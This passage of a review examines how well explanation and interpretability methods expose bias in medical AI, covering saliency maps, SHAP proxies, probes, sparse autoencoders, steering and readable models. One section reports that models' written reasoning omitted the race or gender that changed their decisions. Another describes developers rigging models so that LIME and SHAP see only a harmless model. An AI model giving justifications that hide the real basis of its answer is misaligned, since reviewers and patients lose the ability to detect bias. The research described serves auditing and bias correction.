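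*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But this kind of evaluation compares models that have a shortcut with models that don't, and a hospital checking a product usually has no shortcut-free version for comparison.

### Information with no location

Some information about patients is spread across the whole image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally can't do from a scan. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, and it stayed high at hospitals that had supplied no training data. To predict race, the models had to use information related to it, so this was a good test of whether saliency maps could show where that information was.

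Five radiologists reviewed the maps, and the team described the results as "non-contributory" because no region consistently mattered. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67.

An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), helps explain why. The researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares. Models trained with any one square removed still reached an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91. Models trained on only one square reached 0.87 or 0.88 for each of the top three squares and 0.60 for the least informative. Because so much information is duplicated across squares, a map could correctly highlight almost any part of the upper chest, but covering that part would make little difference.

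The team tried to identify the source in other ways. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Models still recognized race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* that counts of how many pixels had each shade of gray were enough to identify race, even though these counts discard all information about position. If a model uses information like this, a saliency map has no specific region to highlight.

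None of this proves that diagnostic models use race. Banerjee and colleagues took a model trained to detect disease, left its internal layers unchanged, and trained a new final layer to predict race. Its AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.86, so the internal layers contained information about race, but the original model may not have relied on it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work by Ben Glocker and colleagues suggesting that this information matters little. Glocker's team found about as much racial information in single-disease models as in a model trained on ordinary photographs. However, MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research linking models' ability to predict demographics to unequal errors across groups.

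How well models predict race also depends on the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted race much less well from heart ultrasound videos, and that they seemed to rely on other differences between the groups.

### Credit that goes to proxies

With tables of patient data, a model's predictions can differ by race even though an explanation gives race a score of zero. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 30% for patients in the north of a city and 10% for those in the south. Race is one of its inputs, but changing it never changes the prediction. Half the patients are Black and half are White, and 80% of the Black patients live in the north, compared with 20% of the White patients. The average predictions are

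Black patients: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

White patients: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

If the disease is equally common in both groups, this 12-point gap is a bias. A common version of SHAP, which fills in missing inputs with values from randomly chosen patients, assigns zero points to race for every patient and 10 points to living in the north.

Another version fills in missing inputs using patients who share the known ones. For a Black patient in the north, adding race first raises the expected prediction from 20% to 26%, and adding the address then raises it to 30%. If the address comes first, it adds all 10 points and race adds nothing. The average over both orders is 3 points for race and 7 for the address. Both versions are correct, but a reviewer who doesn't know which one the software uses could easily misread the result.

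Several proxies together are harder to notice than one. If ten inputs followed the same racial pattern as the address, and each moved the prediction by 2 points, the gap would still be 12 points. But each input would get only 1 point of credit, and a ranking of inputs might put all ten far below age. A reviewer could find the gap by averaging the attribution scores separately for Black and White patients, but that requires a record of each patient's race, and a reviewer with that record could compare the predictions directly.

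Proxies for sex or race seem to be the norm. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that software could predict people's sex or race from the other inputs in all four datasets they studied, one of which contained intensive-care records.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Balagopalan and colleagues focused mainly on fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model it explains. Some methods explain a complex model by training a simple one to imitate it. LIME, for example, fits a weighted sum of the inputs to match the model's output for patients similar to the one in question. For these methods, fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree, and it can differ between groups.

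An imitation with uneven errors can hide a bias. The researchers proved that

gap in the imitation = gap in the model + (e₁ − e₂),

where a gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions, and e₁ and e₂ are the imitation's average errors for those groups. Suppose a model flags 30% of women and 20% of men, and the imitation flags 25% of each. Its errors are −5 points for women and +5 for men, so the model's 10-point gap disappears from the explanation.

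The largest gap in the study was in data on law students taking the bar exam, where LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. In the intensive-care data, LIME's fidelity differed between men and women by only 1.1 to 1.4 points. But when a small decision tree was trained to imitate a simple model that predicted death, its fidelity measured by AUC differed by 8.1 points between the sexes, while the model's own AUC differed by only 3.6. SHAP had no such gaps when it used every input, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited its explanations to fewer inputs, as people often do to make them readable.

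AI explanations can also match human judgment less well for some surgeons than for others. SAIS, an AI system, rates surgeons' skill from videos and highlights the moments that most affected its rating. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) compared those highlights with moments that trained raters had marked in videos of prostate operations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, SAIS scored about 0.54 for surgeons operating on smaller prostates and 0.47 for those operating on larger ones. The gap was absent at a German hospital and reversed at one in Houston, so checking the explanations at one hospital may reveal little about how they perform at another.

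The team then trained SAIS to highlight the same moments as the raters. For the surgeons with the least reliable explanations, agreement rose from about 0.50 to 0.60 at the original hospital when SAIS rated how they handled the needle, but it barely improved when SAIS rated how they drove the needle through tissue. Better agreement also doesn't show that the highlights reflect the basis for the rating, because a system can learn to highlight what an expert would while basing its rating on something else. SAIS's ratings did, however, become slightly more accurate at most hospitals.

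### Models built to give innocent explanations

A dishonest developer could fool explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. These methods test a model on altered patient records, many of which are unrealistic, such as a record of a pregnant 80-year-old. Software could send real patients' records to a biased model, but detect the unrealistic ones and send them to a harmless model, which the explanation would then describe.

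*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated attacks of this kind against both methods, using data that included criminal-justice records. Such attacks wouldn't hide the bias from a subgroup test, because the software still has to treat real patients unfairly to do harm.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that deliberate deception is one case of a wider problem. In their view, methods that work without access to a model's internals need assumptions about cause and effect, as well as observed data, to establish whether the model's explanations are fair.

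### Should validation come before explanation?

Many of these problems were already known when Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against relying on explanations in health care in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner also worked on the study of race in medical images. Supporters of explainable AI hoped it would earn clinicians' trust, show how models reach their decisions and reduce bias. The three researchers argued that current methods are unlikely to do this for decisions about individual patients. They cautioned against requiring explanations and recommended thorough validation, which means testing a model's results both where developers built it and elsewhere.

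If a saliency map highlights the optic disc, the model may have detected glaucoma, or it may have responded to the size of the disc, as the models in the masking study apparently did. A doctor can't tell which from one patient's map. A test on several hundred patients measures the model's errors directly.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* the same year, argues that a rule requiring explanations would in practice require post-hoc ones, because many authorized devices use models too complex to interpret directly.

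One reply is that developers can benefit from explanations even if doctors can't. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* distinguishes two problems with a model that is hard to understand. It may fail in new places, and doctors may make poor decisions with it. Explanations can help with the first problem without helping with the second. The COVID-19 audit used them for the first, and they may also reveal shortcuts that an outside test would miss.

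This reply is convincing, but it is compatible with most of what Ghassemi and colleagues claimed, because they were arguing about decisions for individual patients. *Beyond Explainability* (2026), a short essay by Hackstadt, an ethics intern at Santa Clara University, combines the two positions. It puts validation first and readable models next, and limits post-hoc explanations to researchers' audits of a whole model.

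Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability against critics who say that it reduces accuracy and that favoring it could therefore be a "lethal prejudice". The debate is unsettled. Cinà and colleagues (2025) reviewed seven arguments about explainable AI in medicine because they found no systematic discussion of them.

There is a strong case for validating a model first when the concern is bias, because subgroup tests can catch a proxy, a diffuse signal or a deceptive model without anyone knowing how the model works. These tests are weakest for groups with few patients, where explanations looked most useful. An explanation can still suggest a problem worth investigating in such a group, but one that looks normal is only weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

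### What has improved since 2025

Saliency maps have improved the most. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image model whose maps change greatly when researchers randomize its layers, so it passes the 2018 test, though only on non-medical images. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. Maps from the medical slice transformer did better. But a map that highlights a lesion doesn't prove that the model used it. Hackstadt cites a 2025 meta-analysis that found low fidelity among explanation methods in medical imaging.

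*SHLIME* (2025) offers a defense against the attacks on LIME and SHAP. Software that suggests possible artifacts, like the tool that described orange stickers in skin images, may eventually alert reviewers to shortcuts they don't suspect.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce the racial information in chest X-ray models instead of explaining it. They cropped each image to a box around the lungs and measured how well a new final layer could predict race. On X-rays from another hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. On X-rays from the original hospital, cropping didn't reduce the racial information.

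There is less sign of progress on proxies or unequal fidelity. Popoola and Sheppard's 2026 survey mostly describes what researchers still need to build. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a July 2026 review, found much more work on explainability than on fairness in the studies it covered.

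## Inspecting the internals of medical language models

Researchers can also study the calculations a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. This might help where post-hoc explanations failed, because information spread across a whole X-ray or many proxies could be represented in one place inside the model.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It updates these lists in a series of layers, mixing in information from other tokens, and uses the result to predict the next token. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*). The numbers in these lists are the model's internal activity. Researchers need tools to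 interpret them because a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

### Presence versus use

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test whether some information is present there. To probe for race, researchers run many patients' records through the model and save the activity h for each patient. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

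P(Black | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

matches the recorded races as closely as possible. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe works on new patients, the activity contains information about race.

A model may not use a patient's race to score disease, even when a probe can recover race from the model's internal activity. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the disease score is x₁ + x₂. If x₁ is 1 higher and x₂ is 1 lower in Black patients than in equally sick White patients, a probe can recover race from x₁ − x₂. But the differences cancel in the disease score, so race has no effect on it.

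One way to probe a model is to train a new final layer to predict race, as Banerjee and colleagues did. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to chest X-rays, using image models with different training histories. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

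| What the model learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The model trained on photographs can't have learned to detect race in X-rays, because it had never processed an X-ray. Its general-purpose features happened to be good enough for a new layer to predict race from them. Glocker and colleagues compare this kind of probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, which means that a positive result shows very little, although a negative one is informative.

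The researchers also looked for signs that the disease model used race. When they plotted patients by the main patterns in the model's activity, younger patients clustered with healthy ones, but patients showed no obvious grouping by race or sex. Statistical tests did find some association between race and the model's outputs. The model detected fluid around the lungs in 71% of affected Black patients and 77% of affected White patients, and this gap remained after the researchers rebalanced the test data for age and disease rates. They found no strong evidence that the model did worse for Black patients by using their race.

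A more direct test is to remove the information and see what changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. For each attribute a, such as race, they estimated the part of the activity X that the attribute predicts, subtracted it, and trained a new disease classifier on the remainder:

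dependence = AUC(X) − AUC(X − X̂(a)).

Probes detected sex with an AUC of 0.94 and race with an AUC of 0.83, but removing sex lowered the AUC for disease by less than 0.001, and removing race lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.77, yet removing it lowered the AUC for disease by 0.018. The gap in AUC between racial groups averaged 0.069, at least 30 times the drop from removing race, and it didn't narrow when the researchers removed race together with related heart conditions. The method subtracts only what a weighted sum can detect, so a more complex probe could still detect race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91.

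*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* also finds demographic information in models for eye disease and skin conditions, and argues that this information leads to gaps between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking this by measuring whether models that contain more information about an attribute also have larger gaps. Such a pattern would be better evidence that models use the information than a single probe would be, though it would still be only a correlation.

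### Sparse autoencoders, steering and ablation

A probe can find only what someone has decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) sorts the activity into features without a list of things to find. It turns the activity x into a longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ keeps the largest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Because the SAE can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to represent something specific that recurs in the data. The SAE that Bouzid and colleagues trained on MAIRA-2 has 16,384 features, with about 256 active at once.

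The features come without names, so researchers usually show a language model some passages in which a feature is strongly active and some in which it isn't, and ask it to describe the feature. They check the description by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.

Many descriptions fail this check. In MAIRA-2, only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 and 46% scored below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. The highest-scoring features had specific clinical meanings, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube. Bouzid and colleagues gave the describing model only text because they doubted it could read X-rays, so some of the unexplained features may correspond to things in the images.

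Unlike a probe, an SAE also lets researchers test whether a feature affects the output. In steering, they turn a feature up by adding a multiple of its column wᵢ in W₂ to the activity,

x′ = x + αwᵢ,

and let the model continue from there. In ablation, they set the feature to zero. If the answer changes, the feature had some influence on it.

Steering a feature may not produce the intended change, however. Steering MAIRA-2 produced more unrelated changes to its reports than related ones. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. Turning up a feature for notifying someone of findings by telephone caused the model to add a collapsed lung to one patient's report. A feature's name therefore doesn't reliably explain why an output changed.

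### A feature for Black patients

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used these tools to look for racial bias in two versions of Gemma-2, an open Google model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model, recorded the highest activity of every SAE feature in each summary, and trained a probe on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or White.

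In each model, the probe gave the most weight to a feature for African American ethnicity. This feature alone predicted that a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the feature must also have been responding to other things.

The researchers needed new descriptions of the model's features because the existing ones came from general text. A public library of feature descriptions labeled one feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital records it was active on heart valve replacements. In clinical text, the race feature was active on the words "Black" and "African American" and on conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as preterm labor. It was also active on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan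 and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

They then tested whether the feature affected the models' answers. They gave each model 500 hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning the feature up increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up features for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

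These numbers are alarming, but they show how much the feature can change a model's answers, not how much more often the models would call a real Black patient belligerent. That's because the researchers chose the strength of the steering on 100 other notes, using a score that rewarded "yes" answers as well as fluent text. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and prison, so increasing it may have suggested a violent history as well as a race. It would still be disturbing for a model to represent the two together, but the experiment can't separate their effects. The comparison with White patients is also imperfect because it used features from later layers, since the middle-layer features for "white" also responded to phrases like "white blood cell".

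The feature may have been most useful as a clue about what to test. Ahsan and Wallace asked about belligerence because they had seen the feature respond to violence, and someone designing a swap test from scratch might never have thought of that question. They cite a paper by Peng and colleagues whose title recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

Software might eventually do more of the searching. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, steer a model toward a concept and record how its SAE features change. They then compare the change for a target concept t with the changes for two reference concepts, r₁ and r₂:

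bias score = |cos(t, r₁) − cos(t, r₂)|.

Here cos measures how closely two changes point in the same direction. If "doctor" is much closer to "male" than to "female", the score is high. In simulated clinical scenarios, the method suggested that a patient's insurance status biased the model's diagnoses. But its scores did not consistently agree with tests of outputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 1.00 with one fairness measure and −0.94 with another. A high score is therefore a reason to run a swap test, but it can't replace one.

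### Written reasoning that leaves out race

Many language models can explain their answers in writing, and a hospital can read these explanations without access to the model's internals. Ahsan and Wallace checked whether the explanations revealed the influence of race. Their prompt asked for the patient's race, then a "yes" or "no" about belligerence, then the reasoning. In one example, the steered model gave the patient's race as African American, changed its answer from "no" to "yes", and cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. They searched all the reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none.

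Steering is an artificial way to change a patient's race, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found the same thing by changing the demographic details in job applications. The paper examined 63 résumés for which these changes altered the hiring decision of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model trained to reason before answering. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. For three other commercial models, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no mention of either.

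Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable for hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. A résumé or hospital note usually contains several acceptable reasons for either decision, so a model can easily produce a plausible justification that has little to do with what determined its answer. A hospital would have reason to investigate if the reasoning mentioned race, but the absence of any mention of race is very weak evidence that the model ignored it.

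### Ablating race in invented and real cases

If a feature causes biased answers, ablating it might remove the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task in which the models invented patients with a given condition. They compared ablation with a sentence in the prompt telling the models to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Anti-bias prompt | Feature ablated |
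|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation outperformed the prompt in every case. The study doesn't give a correct share for each condition, and two of the conditions actually are more common in Black patients, but the original figures are clearly exaggerated.

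The researchers then moved to more realistic tasks. The models read hospital notes and answered whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions, or read cases from a published set called Q-Pain and decided whether to offer pain medication. Each case came in a Black and a White version. To detect small differences, the researchers compared the model's lean toward "yes",

d = log[P(yes) / P(no)],

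and took the gap between the two versions, d(Black) − d(White). All five gaps they measured were statistically significant. The largest was 0.51, for fibroids in the larger model. If a White patient had a 50% chance of a "yes", a gap of that size would give an otherwise identical Black patient about a 62% chance. For pain medication, the smaller model favored Black patients and the larger one favored White patients.

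This time ablation had almost no effect. The team zeroed every race or ethnicity feature they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The models' lean toward "yes" changed by at most 2.9%. The racial gap narrowed by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and didn't change in the other three tests. In the fibroids example, the Black patient's chance would fall from 62% to 61%. Ablating race features in five layers at once worked no better.

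Telling the model in the prompt not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and pushed the model toward "yes" for White patients. A hospital can add such an instruction to many products in a minute, so it is a demanding baseline for any method that requires access to the model's internals.

### Why ablation did so little

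Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model's representation of race is fairly concentrated when the task is simple, but becomes dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts when the model processes a real patient's notes. If a feature for high blood pressure also carries information about race, ablating it would remove medical information that the model needs. If the feature is left in place, a reviewer would have to work out whether its activation reflected race, which the SAE was supposed to reveal.

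The researchers suggest this possibility but didn't test it directly. The SAE may also have captured race badly, leaving much of the information in features with unrelated names or in the part of the model's activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of lending decisions, is consistent with either explanation. Steering showed that racial information affected the model's decisions, but SAEs at four layers yielded no features with a recognizable racial meaning.

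Earlier work had suggested that information about race is more spread out inside a model than information about sex. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They ran the open model OLMo-7B on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved its activity for the last word. Then they asked it to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis and pasted in the saved activity at the name of the disease. Without patching, 94% of the invented patients were women, compared with about 76% of real US patients. Patching a single middle layer, with the pasted activity at least doubled, made every patient a man and left the rest of the description largely intact.

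Race was harder to change than sex. It depended on both early and middle layers, and patching one layer had less effect. Patching several neighboring layers together worked better, which suggests that the information about race was more dispersed.

The same team used patching to test for bias in 1,000 hospital notes about patients with anxiety. OLMo-7B classified patients as at risk of depression 8.3 percentage points more often when it was patched to represent them as Black than when it was patched to represent them as White. Writing the patient's race into the note instead gave a gap of 4.3 points in the same direction. The patched result varied considerably across four wordings of the question, so it isn't clear that patching revealed more bias than an ordinary swap test would.

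Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined individual neurons, the units that write information into a model's activity. They trained separate probes on clinical sentences that stated a patient's race and on sentences that only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. In all three models they studied, the probes identified partly different neurons for the two kinds of sentence. The neurons for stated race were linked to words such as "African" and "Asian", while those for hints were linked to places such as Haiti and Moscow. Removing the neurons for stated race could therefore leave a model's response to hints largely intact.

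The researchers then asked the models to guess patients' race from the hints. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the activity of the neurons for stated race corrected about 80% of those errors. Reversing the neurons for hints corrected fewer, even though those neurons were more active. A neuron's activity was therefore a poor guide to its influence, just as the presence of race information in the X-ray models was a poor guide to whether it affected their output. The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had only three races to choose from and the intervention suppressed the incorrect answer. The researchers did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

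### Better results in hiring

Karvonen and Marks had much more success in removing the influence of race and gender from hiring decisions. Simple anti-bias prompts worked well in basic tests but failed when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

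Their alternative was to edit the activity of four open models. For race, they averaged each model's activity over texts about White people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the average position is 2 for one group and 4 for the other, everyone ends up at 3. The edit leaves all other directions unchanged and applies to every token in every layer.

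It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only hint of race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the researchers had derived the direction from texts that indicated race more openly. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

The difference from the clinical results could come from the method. A direction can capture information that an SAE would split among hundreds of features, and editing every layer makes that information harder for the model to recover. The difference could also come from the subject, because little in a résumé is legitimately related to race, while a hospital note may be full of conditions whose frequency differs between groups. Applying the same edit to hospital notes would help separate these explanations, though it may not work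 as well there. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan in which removing racial information from two smaller models only halved the bias and worked poorly with differently worded prompts.

Even a perfect edit would fix only one kind of bias. It could make a model give the same answer to two patients who differ only in race, but it wouldn't teach the model to recognize a disease it misses more often in one group. In the X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, removing race did not close the gap between racial groups. Closing such a gap may require better data or retraining.

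### Who can look inside

These methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which users of closed models don't have. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could edit only open models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Epic, a major supplier of health-record software, had already built GPT-4 into its product, but Ahsan and colleagues used OLMo-7B because GPT-4's internals were unavailable. A hospital that uses a closed model can run swap tests on it but must rely on the developer for anything further.

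Examining the training data can't fully make up for this lack of access. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) studied a small, open model trained on hospital notes and concluded that the model's demographic associations came mostly from amplification inside the model, not from the notes. ClinicalBERT's earlier training on other text may explain part of this result. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who read every note could misjudge how strongly the model linked a group with a stereotype.

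A hospital also cannot assume that findings from open models apply to the closed one it uses. The three models that Hu and colleagues studied were similar in size, yet Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B mostly misidentified White patients as Asian, while Mistral-7B mostly misidentified them as Black.

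## Correcting a bias once it has been found

The right correction for a bias depends on its cause, and so does the information that developers need to make it.

| Cause | Usual correction | What developers need to know | Where they can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | Predict a different label | What the label records, and a better alternative | Documentation, clinical records |
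| Too few patients from a group | Collect more data, or give the group more weight | Which group, and how its errors compare | Documentation, subgroup tests |
| The model uses a shortcut | Balance the data, remove the shortcut or penalize its use | What the shortcut is, and which records contain it | Dataset audits, explanations |
| Past treatment changed the outcomes | Edit the model's rule, or change the label | Which rule is wrong, and how doctors treated these patients | Readable models, clinicians |
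| The cutoff suits one group better than another | Move the cutoff | Each group's error rates at each cutoff | Subgroup tests |

### Changing the label and adding patients

Choosing a better label corrected most of the bias in the care-management algorithm and did not require looking inside the model. If the records contain no better label, someone has to create one, for example by having specialists re-examine a sample of patients.

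Collecting more data makes sense when a disease looks different in a group that is rare in the training data. Brown and colleagues' *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* gives the example of hereditary hair loss, which follows a different pattern in women than in men.

Developers who can't get more data often give the records they have more weight. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all patients, so a small group hardly affects the result. A method called Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) instead looks for the model settings θ that minimize the error of the worst-served group:

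min over θ of [max over g of L_g(θ)],

where L_g is the average error in group g. The method needs a group label for every training record.

Giving examples extra weight doesn't add information. In the earlier skin dataset example, counting each of the 40 cancers on dark skin 49 times would give them the same total weight as the 1,960 on light skin. But the model would still have only 40 cancers on dark skin to learn from, and it might memorize them.

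In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a model to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images had different tints. All but eight of the cancer images came from one hospital, and all but eight of the healthy images came from the other. The model classified every training image correctly, including these exceptions, but on new images its accuracy for one of the two rare combinations of hospital and diagnosis was only 9.2%.

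### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs.

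Another method produced written rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent these patients home without that care.

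The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant patients had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could change its single asthma weight.

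Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built a more accurate readable model from one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts it to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], and β₀ is a baseline score. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points one input, such as age, adds or subtracts at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that shows the same for a pair of inputs. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, enough to raise an otherwise average patient's risk to about 23%.

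The model had 46 terms that each used one input and 10 that each used a pair. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Two methods that combine many decision trees, and are much harder to read, reached at most 0.849. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model was about as accurate as those networks.

The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. An expert could correct this by setting the asthma term to zero or changing it so that asthma raised the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one leaves the average score unchanged. The model also gave lower scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that researchers on the earlier project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or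 more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before editing those terms.

A subgroup test on the same records would have missed the problem, because patients with asthma really did die less often and the model's low scores for them were accurate. Caruana (2022) notes in slides for a talk that predictions like these give a model high accuracy on the test set. The slides describe the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. This case is probably the best evidence that interpretability can find a bias that testing misses. Documentation might also have helped if it had explained that the label recorded deaths after whatever care patients received.

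The correction involves some guesswork. Most of the asthma patients received intensive care, so we can't tell from the data how many would have died without it. Setting the asthma term to zero gives asthma patients the same risk score as otherwise identical patients without asthma, which may still be too low. Caruana and colleagues didn't test an edited model on new patients.

### The case for readable models and its limits

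Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build readable models from the start, because trying to explain unreadable ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an unreadable model, and that most people don't try to build a readable one.

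The pneumonia results support this argument when the input is a table of patient data. A readable model also avoids unfaithful explanations, because a reviewer reads the same curves that produce the score. But it can learn the same biases as any other model, and someone with medical knowledge still has to notice them.

One limit is size, because experts are unlikely to check thousands of curves as carefully as 56. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that used 3,956 inputs to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as the best unreadable method, with an AUC of 0.783, but it had 4,456 terms. The researchers presented only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

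Correlated inputs make editing less reliable. Suppose asthma and wheezing always occurred together. A model that subtracted 0.4 points for asthma and nothing for wheezing would make the same predictions as one that subtracted 0.2 for each. Deleting the asthma term would remove the whole error from the first model but only half of it from the second. If the developers removed asthma from the inputs and retrained the model, it would subtract the full 0.4 points for wheezing. Real inputs rarely match this closely, but Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input can change the curves for correlated inputs.

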